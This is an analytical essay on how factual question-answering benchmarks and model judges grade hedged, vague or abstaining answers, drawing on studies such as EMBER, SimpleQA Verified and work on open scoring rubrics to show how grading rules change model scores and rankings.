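Quiz competitions try to decide in advance which answers will count. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe how question writers specify which answers the quizmaster should accept, which to reject, and which need more detail. If the answer is "potential energy", the quizmaster accepts "gravitational potential energy", rejects "potential", and asks a contestant who answers "energy" to be more specific. The question also has to make clear how much detail is required, for example "month and year required".

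Prompting is an attractive way to handle "the early 1910s" because the contestant can replace a vague answer with a precise one, so the quizmaster doesn't have to decide what the vague one is worth. A benchmark could do the same with a follow-up question. This would require a second round of replies, and the question may lead a model to guess a year that it would sensibly have left out.

### Strict and lenient grades side by side

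Another option is to grade every reply twice, as Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) did in *FreshLLMs*. The paper introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions, many about facts that change. The relaxed grade depends mainly on whether the main answer is correct. The strict grade also requires every other claim in the reply to be true and up to date. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 answers and agreed on 99% of them under the relaxed rules and 96% under the strict ones.

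This separates disagreements about the main answer from disagreements about the rest of the reply, but it helps little with hedged answers. Under both sets of rules, a reply gets credit only if it gives a confident, definitive answer or makes the right answer obvious. A rater still has to decide whether "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" meets that standard.

A benchmark's two grades could instead differ in how they treat hedging. For the Curie question, a strict grade might accept only reply (a), which gives 1911 and no other year. A lenient grade might also accept (b), (c) and (d), because they are true and narrow the date to a few years. The model would then get one reply in seven right under the strict grade and four in seven under the lenient one, and readers could see how much its score depends on the choice of grade. But people usually want a single number to compare models,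 and a developer can quote whichever score looks better.

### Appeals and votes

When raters still disagree, someone else can decide. In the quiz competitions that Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe, a contestant can protest a ruling. If the tournament director can't settle the protest, the two sides agree on a written summary of the dispute. Experts acceptable to both sides then decide it without knowing who is involved. Television quizzes have similar procedures. On *Jeopardy!*, a contestant answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon might use to look inside you, and a panel of judges later ruled that this was also correct, though more general than the expected answer.

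Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest that benchmarks have all developers submit their systems at the same time, see the questions and answers, and protest any grades they think are wrong before the scores become final. To show why this might matter, they examined 100 questions on which one leading system had beaten another by the automatic score. About two thirds of these wins were spurious, mostly because the two answers were essentially identical.

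Appeals should produce better grades for contested replies, but they are slow and need a new set of questions each time. They may also introduce a bias, because developers have reason to protest when a grader rejects "either 1911 or 1913" but not when a grader wrongly accepts it. Graders would avoid this bias by referring doubtful cases to an expert, whichever way they lean.

A majority vote is quicker, but it hides how close the vote was and can end in a tie. The four annotators split evenly on three of Gupta and colleagues' 38 complete replies, so the team left those out when comparing the judge with the majority. The judge's kappa against the majority label was 0.70 on the remaining 35 replies and 0.93 on the replies that all four annotators had labelled the same way. The judge therefore does well where people find the label obvious, but the label for a hedged answer may often not be obvious.

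### Keeping the whole spread of grades

The last option is to treat disagreement as part of the result. In their second paper, Voorhees and Tice (2000) argue that evaluations need to accommodate assessors' differences because users of the technology will differ in similar ways. If half of users would be satisfied with "the early 1910s" and half would not, any single grade will be wrong for half of them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger mention similar work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where researchers have argued for keeping the full range of people's interpretations.

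A benchmark could publish the share of raters who accepted each reply. If three of four accepted "the early 1910s", that reply would score 0.75. This partial credit comes from people's verdicts rather than a formula, so it partly addresses the complaint that weights such as 0.5 and 0.83 are arbitrary.

Scoring a reply by the share of raters who accept it requires several raters per reply, and four are too few to measure that share accurately for a single reply. If 75% of all possible raters would accept an answer, the share in a random group of four has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of replies would be much more precise. The share also doesn't distinguish between reasons for rejecting an answer. Two replies could both score 0.75, one because a rater wanted more detail and the other because a rater misread the question, and only the first reflects a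 difference of opinion about what counts as an answer.

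## Whether model judges mark hedged answers down

A model judge can replace human raters on hedged answers only if it treats hedges as people would. TruthfulQA's GPT-judge tended to misclassify qualified answers, but those answers also differed from plain ones in length and content. A test can isolate the effect of a hedge by adding one to a graded answer, changing nothing else, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

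### Adding a hedge and nothing else

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports such a test, called EMBER. The researchers started with 2,000 answers that people had already graded as correct or incorrect. The answers came from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer once with a weakener and once with a strengthener, without changing its meaning. The phrases came from the 20 weakeners and 20 strengtheners that language models used most often, and each appeared in proportion to how often models used it. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand and adjusted about 2%.

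Five judges then saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the reply, and had to say "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply was correct. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the human grade for GPT-4's answers:

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, with weakener | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, with weakener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
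| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the paper's main table, which seems to have swapped the figures for right and wrong answers. The main table shows this judge's accuracy on right answers rising from 86.5% to 88.5% when they contain a weakener, but the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions combine to a fall from 91.7% to 88.5%. So GPT-4-turbo is probably not an exception, although the paper describes it as one that prefers answers with weakeners.

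All five judges therefore rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B accepted more than half of the plain wrong answers but only 13% of the hedged ones. Hedging did not make it better at spotting errors, since it also rejected more than half of the hedged right answers.

Hedging can lower a model's score substantially. People judged 84.4% of GPT-4's answers correct. Based on the figures in the table, GPT-4o as judge would accept about 81% of GPT-4's answers if they were plain and 64% if they were hedged. It would accept about 78% of New Bing's plain answers, so hedging would move GPT-4 from slightly ahead of New Bing to far behind it, even though GPT-4 would get no more questions wrong.

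The penalty was smaller for New Bing's answers. Adding a weakener to the correct ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in judging them from 88.9% to 82.3%, a third of the drop for GPT-4's answers. New Bing's answers may have been longer, making the added phrase less noticeable, but the paper doesn't examine this.

Judges also accepted fewer right answers when the answers contained a strengthener, such as "I am confident", though the drop was usually smaller than with a weakener. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPT-4's right answers fell from 95.0% to 90.1% with strengtheners. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell to 77.9%, almost as low as with a weakener, so this judge may have been reacting to any extra phrase rather than to doubt in particular.

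### What a "No" can mean

EMBER counts every changed verdict as a failure, on the grounds that a hedge doesn't affect whether an answer is true. This fits the matching view. But the judges' prompt, unlike SimpleQA's, didn't mention hedges, so EMBER measures what judges do by default. Judges given clear rules about hedges might change fewer verdicts.

The judges also had only two grades, so a judge that classed a reply as an abstention could only mark it "No". Some of the weakeners do sound like abstentions. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up 10.3% of all weakeners, and "I don't know" another 4.4%. A further 6.7% were "seems unlikely", which can reverse a claim instead of weakening it, as when a correct answer of 1911 becomes "It seems unlikely that it was 1911".

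Together these three phrases account for 21.4% of the weakeners. GPT-4o changed its verdict from "Yes" to "No" on 19.4% of GPT-4's right answers, so in principle these phrases could explain its entire fall. The published totals combine all the weakeners, so they can't show whether GPT-4o mainly rejected replies that sounded like abstentions or also made the clear mistake of rejecting replies like "I'm not sure, but it was 1911".

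This explanation can't account for every judge's results. Llama-3-8B rejected an additional 47% of the right answers, more than twice the share that contained the three phrases. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo rejected only about an additional 3%, so they must have accepted most replies of the form "I don't know, but it was 1911". Even with the same prompt, judges evidently differ on when a hedged answer counts as an abstention.

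### The comparison with human raters

To see whether people react to hedges in the same way, the researchers recruited nine raters and divided them into three groups of three. Each group graded the same 100 answers in a different version:

| Version | Accuracy | Average kappa between raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 87.3% | 0.786 |
| With strengthener | 87.3% | 0.739 |
| With weakener | 87.0% | 0.676 |

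The human raters' accuracy on plain and hedged answers differed by only one judgement in 300. With hedging, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten points across right and wrong answers from both GPT-4 and New Bing, and the human ratings would surely have shown some sign of a change that big. The paper's conclusion that people ignore the hedge is therefore probably right, at least in ruling out an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

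The evidence is weaker for small effects. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by only about one point on the same combined measure, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from zero with nine raters. Combined accuracy can also hide a shift toward rejecting hedged answers, because rejecting more of them lowers accuracy on the right ones and raises it on the wrong ones.

The kappas suggest that hedges made raters agree less with one another. Average accuracy can stay the same even so, if one rater becomes stricter and another more lenient. But different people graded each version, so the group that saw the hedged answers may have agreed less anyway. Giving each rater a mixture of plain and hedged answers would have separated these explanations.

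### When a judge has to choose between two replies

EMBER also includes a test in which the judge picks the better of two replies to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers ran each of the 823 comparisons in both orders, because judges can favour whichever reply comes first. When both replies were plain, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. When only the correct reply was hedged, this fell to 88.3%. Llama-3-70B fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong reply more often than the right one.

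When both replies were hedged, accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B scored 78.9%, slightly above its result for two plain replies. Hedging therefore mainly hurts a model when its competitor doesn't hedge, as is usual when an honest model competes with an overconfident one.

Llama-3-70B judged replies from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when both wrote plainly, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedging phrases to its replies.

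This result is weaker evidence of misjudged correctness than it looks, because both replies could be right, or both wrong, and the judge still had to pick a winner. If two replies both give 1911 and one adds "but I'm not certain", a judge can reasonably prefer the other. The 16.5-point fall in the earlier test is a better measure of Llama-3-70B's bias, because the plain reply there was always wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by such comparisons would still reflect the 35.8-point fall, whether or not each choice was a mistake.

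### Preference scores

Many scores in AI development measure which replies people prefer, not whether the replies are correct. Developers collect pairs of replies, ask people which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model then scores a chatbot's replies during training, and the chatbot learns to give fewer of the kinds that score low.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested one such model on replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with weakeners −1.86, the same order as in EMBER.

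Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in the data used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and in 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts. The researchers conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty.

That conclusion seems too strong. The hedged and unhedged texts differ in more than the hedge, so the hedged ones may be worse in other ways. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected hedged answers more often. The gap in the preference data is also small, while the reward model's penalty is severe.

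Even so, people respond to hedges when deciding whether to trust an answer. In another of the paper's experiments, 25 people saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain replies and replies with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply began with a weakener.

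This is consistent with EMBER's human results, because EMBER's raters had the reference answer and so gained no further evidence from a hedge about whether the reply was right. Someone without the answer can use the hedge as evidence. People seem to ignore hedges when marking against an answer key and to use them when deciding what to believe, and both are sensible.

The model judges in EMBER had the answer key too, yet hedges affected some of them much as they might affect a person without the key. Their training could be responsible. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences use more strengtheners than weakeners, while the models they started from do the reverse. A bias toward confident language could carry over into grading, but neither paper tests this. One test would be to compare a judge's verdicts before and after preference training.

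### Removing the hedge from a reward model's score

More recent reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one then at the top of a public ranking. Each model scored answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The answers began with either "The answer is..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

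Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a direct wrong answer. TruthfulQA's raw truth scores give the same order. But the reward models preferred direct answers almost regardless of correctness. When only the right answer was hedged, the models chose it over a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points.

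On school mathematics problems, the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one 0.7% of the time.

The researchers' correction relies on how a reward model works. The model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and calculates the reward from that list. If hedging shifts the list in a consistent direction, it should be possible to remove the shift before the model calculates the reward:

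1. Take many question-and-answer pairs and write each answer in a hedged and a direct form.
2. Average the hidden states of the hedged answers and those of the direct answers, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the hedge direction **p**.
3. For any new reply with hidden state **h**, measure how far **h** points along **p** and subtract that part: **h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.
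4. Calculate the reward from **h**′ instead of **h**.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the hedge direction were (0, 1). The correction would change the state to (3, 0) without retraining the model, so the second number could no longer affect the reward.

After the correction, the average penalty for hedging a right answer was between −3.6 and 1.8 points (a negative penalty means hedged answers did slightly better). On a general test of reward models, accuracy changed by less than one point for four of the models and fell by 2.2 points for the oldest and weakest.

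The correction can also make a model judge prefer unnecessary hedges. On one general-knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct form of a right answer almost every time, whether or not it could pick out the right answer itself. After the correction, it preferred the direct form 65% of the time when it could and 34% when it couldn't. This is much closer to the ideal of preferring a hedge only when the model can't pick out the right answer. But it also means the model preferred an unnecessary hedge about a third of the time when it could, and a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to hedge too much.

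The method may not transfer easily to judges of correctness. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for most of their judges. A judge that has to recognise abstentions also needs to notice phrases such as "I don't know", and removing the hedge direction could make it worse at that.

### Too lenient or too strict

Judges also make mistakes about partly informative answers, and there the evidence points in both directions. In *Judging the Judges*, human raters followed a rule that an answer must be as specific as the reference, so "December" is incorrect if the reference is "December 20". The researchers sorted wrong answers from a small Llama model by type of error and checked how many of each type two of the best judges rejected:

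| Type of error | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong person, place or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too few items | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Both judges therefore accepted most of the answers that people rejected as too vague. Their prompts may not have included the rule. The paper describes the judge prompts as based on the raters' guidelines, but the only instruction in the template it prints for the main experiment is to decide whether the reply is correct, based on the references.

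The paper also estimates leniency with a simple model, which assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses. Leniency is the probability that a guessing judge marks the answer "correct", which would be 0.5 for an impartial judge. It was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3 70B, so by this measure judges tend to accept answers when they guess.

The same paper also reports that the better judges wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accept. A lenient judge can still do this if there are few wrong answers to accept. For GPT-4 Turbo, this finding is compatible with leniency if more than 69% of the answers were right.

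Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, found a judge that was clearly too strict. They tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, using the National Fire Agency's official answers as references. People and a GPT-4o judge both graded GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected an answer that people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people had rejected in only 0.9%. This means it rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct.

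The paper gives conflicting explanations for the judge's wrong rejections. One passage describes an answer that is factually consistent but not specific enough, which a person would accept and the judge might reject. A later analysis of individual cases attributes most of the wrong rejections to answers that were *more* detailed than a brief official answer, and adds that the judge often accepted generic ones. If the later analysis is right, this judge was also lenient with vague answers, and was strict about extra detail.

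Differences in the prompts may explain much of the contrast. Chae and colleagues told their judge to accept an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one, which encourages checking for missing points. The trivia references were only a few words long, so a judge could easily accept a vague answer as a match.

Neither study tested hedged answers, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B were also judges in EMBER, where they rejected only about 3% more of GPT-4's right answers when the answers were hedged. In the trivia study, they accepted at least two thirds of the answers that people had rejected as too vague. These two judges may therefore be more likely to misgrade a vague answer like "the early 1910s" than a hedged one like "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain".

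### What helps

Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy, but the results are mixed. In EMBER, the researchers tried two changes with Llama-3-70B. One was a warning that expressions of certainty or doubt in the reply "may be deceiving". The other was to have the judge write out its reasoning before its verdict. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge lost when the correct answer was hedged:

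| Prompt | Single answers | Choice between two replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With a warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With written reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The paper concludes that both changes make judges more robust, but this holds only for comparisons between two replies. Both changes made the problem worse when judges graded single answers, which is how factual benchmarks usually work. The warning is also poorly worded for this purpose, because a judge could take "deceiving" as a reason to distrust a hedged reply. A fairer test would have told judges to count a hedged answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

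Detailed rules may not be enough either. *Judging the Judges* tested four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens (words or parts of words). The best judges agreed with people slightly more often when the prompt contained more guidance, but weaker judges agreed less often.

A stronger judge generally helps, but a newer one isn't necessarily better. GPT-4o was the newest of EMBER's five judges and had the second-largest fall on single answers, yet it was the least affected when choosing between two replies. All five are old by late-2026 standards, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to current models. GPT-4o's figures are still relevant because it remains the default judge for SimpleQA in Inspect Evals, and Chae and colleagues used it in 2026.

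A third grade, "not attempted", would give judges a separate category for replies that sound like abstentions. On benchmarks that penalise errors, a right answer that a judge rejects could then lose fewer points, since it might be graded "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". It would still get no credit, however, and Haas and colleagues' stress test found that grades were unstable at the boundary between attempts and abstentions.

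Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. In EMBER, all five judges marked hedged answers down. If their verdicts on GPT-4's right answers were averaged, the score would still fall by 15.5 points when the answers were hedged. That is five times the fall with Llama-3-70B as the only judge, so one well-chosen judge would be better than that panel.

Benchmark designers can choose such a judge by repeating EMBER's test on their own data. They could add "I'm not sure, but" to a few hundred replies that the judge has accepted and count how many it now rejects. Doing the same with "I don't know, but" would show where the judge starts to treat a hedge as an abstention.

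## How much the grading rule changes a model's score

Two judges can each treat hedges consistently and still give the same model very different scores because they follow different rules. Benchmarks also combine grades into scores in different ways, and some of these scores depend much more than others on which replies count as abstentions.

### From grades to a score

Suppose a model gives *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* abstentions. Benchmarks use at least four scores:

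- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- Accuracy given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)
- Penalty score = (*c* − *L* × *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *n*), where *L* is the number of points an error costs

Wei and colleagues summarize a model's SimpleQA results in a single number, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given attempted, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts needs an accuracy of only about 18% for the same F-score.

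These scores reward guessing under different conditions. Guessing always raises expected accuracy, because an abstention scores zero and a guess might be right. Under the penalty score, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* points on average and loses *L*(1 − *p*), so guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is above *L* / (1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine.

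The threshold for the F-score is less obvious. Wei and colleagues show that guessing raises the expected F-score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. This is true, but a much less confident guess is often enough. To find the exact threshold, suppose the model replaces one abstention with a guess:

1. The number of abstentions falls by one, and the number of either correct or incorrect answers rises by one. The denominator, 2*c* + 2*i* + *n*, therefore rises by exactly 1 whether or not the guess is right.
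2. The numerator, 2*c*, rises by 2 if the guess is right, so it rises by 2*p* on average.
3. If *D* is the old denominator, the expected new score is (2*c* + 2*p*) / (*D* + 1). This is higher than the old score, 2*c* / *D*, when *p* is above *c* / *D*.
4. Since *c* / *D* is half of 2*c* / *D*, the threshold is half the current F-score.

A model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its F-score. An F-score can't exceed 100%, so a model that is more than 50% sure always gains by guessing. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess that has more than a 15% chance of being right, the same threshold as under a penalty of only 0.18 points per error. The F-score therefore does little to discourage weak models from guessing, and it discourages guessing more as models improve.

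### The same hundred replies

To see the effect of the grading rule alone, suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows:

- 40 answers are correct.
- 25 are wrong.
- 10 are "I don't know".
- 15 are lists like "either 1911 or 1913", which include the right answer but don't choose it.
- 10 are true but coarse, like "the early 1910s".

Everyone agrees about the facts, so the only question is how to grade the last 25 replies:

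| Treatment of lists and coarse answers | Accuracy | Accuracy given attempted | F-score | Penalty score (*L* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists are errors, coarse answers are abstentions | 40% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 0% |
| Both are abstentions | 40% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 15% |
| Both are errors | 40% | 44.4% | 42.1% | −10% |
| Both are correct | 65% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 40% |

In order, the rows follow the prompts of OpenAI's SimpleQA, Google's SimpleQA Verified, *Why Don't You Know?* and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the last with a lenient judge.

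The model scores 52.5% if lists and coarse answers get half marks. It scores 75% if every reply that contains nothing false counts as a success, as on TruthfulQA's truth scale, and 65% if a reply must also be informative.

Accuracy stays at 40% in the first three rows, so it is the safest score to use with an inconsistent judge. The penalty score is the most sensitive. With a penalty of nine points per error, grading the 15 lists as errors instead of abstentions lowers it from −185% to −320%.

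These differences are large enough to change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model never hedges or abstains and gets 46 of the 100 questions right. Its accuracy, accuracy given attempted and F-score are all 46%. Its F-score is higher than the hedging model's if lists are counted as errors, but lower if they are counted as abstentions.

The second model doesn't necessarily have more knowledge, either. If the hedging model had picked one year at random from each of its 15 two-year lists, it would have gotten 7.5 more answers right on average, for an accuracy of 47.5%. This also supports half marks, since they give a two-item list what a random choice from it would earn on average. By the same reasoning, a list of four should earn a quarter of a mark.

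The example deliberately includes many hedged replies. If only three of the 100 replies were lists and the other 12 were plain abstentions, counting the lists as errors would lower accuracy given attempted from 61.5% to 58.8%.

### Models that abstain more than others

On real benchmarks, the choice of score matters most when one model abstains much more often than another. The table uses results that Haas and colleagues published in 2025 for SimpleQA Verified. The penalty scores follow from the published percentages:

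| Model | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy given attempted | F-score | Penalty score (*L* = 1) | Penalty score (*L* = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 11.7% | −75.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 7.2% | −80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 34.9% | −28.2% | −153.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 2.9% | −29.7% |

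GPT-4o is well ahead of Claude Opus 4 on accuracy and also ahead on F-score. But Claude Opus 4 has the second-highest accuracy given attempted of the 13 models tested, because it answered only 16.3% of the questions wrongly, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o. Under the penalty score, Claude Opus 4 overtakes GPT-4o once the penalty for an error reaches about a third of a point. With a three-point penalty, it ranks first of the 13, but its score is still below zero, which is what a model would get for abstaining every time.

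The accuracy figures don't show that Claude Opus 4 knew less than GPT-4o, because Opus 4 may have been able to guess many of the answers it withheld. Epoch AI largely removes this problem by instructing models to guess. It also reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score, because accuracy is easier to interpret and the two are nearly equal when models hardly ever abstain.

The published results don't show how many of the abstentions were plain refusals and how many were vague answers or lists. If a stricter rule turned about 29% of Claude Opus 4's abstentions into errors, its accuracy given attempted would fall to GPT-4o's level. GPT-4o abstained on only 3% of the questions, so the same change could hardly affect its score. How a grader treats uncertain replies therefore matters much more for a model that often abstains.

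On the factual recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, o3 answered 1.3 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5, but it also answered about ten percentage points more of them incorrectly. GPT-5 would therefore score higher under any rule that deducts more than about 0.13 points for each wrong answer. It also has the higher F-score, 59.7% to 57.6%. The test's grader can return a fourth grade, "unknown", but the other three seem to account for nearly all of both models' replies.

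The company Artificial Analysis publishes a *hallucination rate* for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on the benchmark in spring 2026, the highest until then, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%.

That rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer to 43% of the questions and gave wrong answers to a little under 39% of them. A model with 10% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% would give wrong answers to 45%. The rate also depends heavily on how the grader treats lists. For the hundred replies above, it is 42% if lists and coarse answers both count as non-answers, and 67% if lists count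 as errors.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't weigh the risk of guessing without information about the penalty for errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

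An open rubric can state either a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and an error earns 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*) points for an error. For example, 75% credit for abstaining gives a model the same incentive as a three-point penalty for errors. Under either rule, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

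Stating the rule can change which model looks more accurate. Given only the SimpleQA questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and o4-mini on only 2.6%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

GPT-5-mini's F-score on the plain questions was 23.4%, so by the derivation above, extra guesses would raise it only if more than 11.7% of them were right. The instruction led the model to attempt another 61.7% of the questions. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but its F-score fell to 22.0%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9.4% of the extra guesses were right, which is below the 11.7% threshold.

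Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models of early 2026 with four different penalties. The table takes the scores for penalties of three and nine from Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which reprints them for comparison with smaller models:

| Model | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
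| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Raising the penalty for an error from zero to nine exactly reverses the ranking of the four models. Gemini 3 Pro knew by far the most answers but was the worst at abstaining when errors were heavily penalised. With a penalty of three or nine, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so small gaps between models shouldn't be taken too seriously.

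They also argue that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce errors. As an example, they had each model answer twice, check whether its two answers were consistent, and abstain if they weren't. On the plain questions, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With an open rubric, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

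The result for zero is a little less impressive than it seems. The rubric told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues changed the method and had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. This version adds no abstentions, which were the main reason for the lower accuracy on the plain questions.

### What a stated penalty leaves to the grader

An open rubric gives the penalty for an error but doesn't define what counts as one. Even a model with exact probabilities for 1911 and 1913 couldn't predict whether "either 1911 or 1913" would be penalized without information about how the grader treats lists.

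Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their formula assumes that someone has already sorted the replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions, a division they call "deliberately simple". They would also like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess". In their experiments, the standard SimpleQA judge sorted the replies.

Test writers could state the grading rule along with the penalty, for example that a reply must settle on a single year, or that "the early 1910s" earns half a point. This would be fairer to the model but would make the test less natural. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, as Kalai and colleagues note, and they are even less likely to explain how they would grade a list.

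Models also may not follow a stated rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the same short factual questions with different stated thresholds. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, average abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often.

The wording of the permitted reply affected abstention much more than the threshold did. When Moon added a line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate at a 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. Even with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still hardly changed how often the models abstained.

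These results may not apply to larger models, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon's results suggest that frequent abstention alone doesn't prove a model is adjusting to the stakes. The model may abstain simply because abstaining is one of the permitted replies.

### When two graders disagree about what an abstention is

Moon also shows how much a score can depend on the definition of an abstention. Its main grader, the model judge Qwen3-30B, used the SimpleQA prompt and decided from the whole reply whether the tested model had attempted the question. Moon compared this judge with a simple program that counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

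The program's list of phrases makes it treat similar hedged answers differently. It would count "I'm not sure, but it was 1911" as an abstention because it contains "not sure", and "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain" as an answer because "not certain" isn't on the list. The SimpleQA prompt treats both as correct answers.

The judge and the program disagreed about many replies. When the question stated a threshold of 75% without the "I abstain" line, the judge classed about 20% of replies as abstentions. More than a third of those abstentions had none of the program's phrases in their first sentence. For three of the four model families, almost none of the abstentions had one there.

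Moon calculated the effect on the score of the released version of OLMo 3 7B, using the same 75% threshold and therefore a three-point penalty. On 1,000 questions, the model scored −0.234 when Moon used the judge's abstentions and graded the model's actual replies. It scored −0.543, or 0.309 lower, when Moon used the program's abstentions and graded each answered question by the guess the model had made when told never to abstain.

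The different definitions of an abstention accounted for 0.273 of that gap, and the different answers for the remaining 0.036. It is possible to trace roughly where the 0.273 comes from:

1. The program treated 143 replies as answers that the judge had treated as abstentions.
2. The model's guesses on those questions were right only 18% of the time. With a penalty of three points, each therefore cost 3 × 0.82 − 0.18, or about 2.28 points, on average.
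3. Spread over 1,000 questions, the 143 replies lowered the program's score by about 0.33.
4. The program treated another 64 replies as abstentions that the judge had treated as answers, which raised its score by about 0.05.

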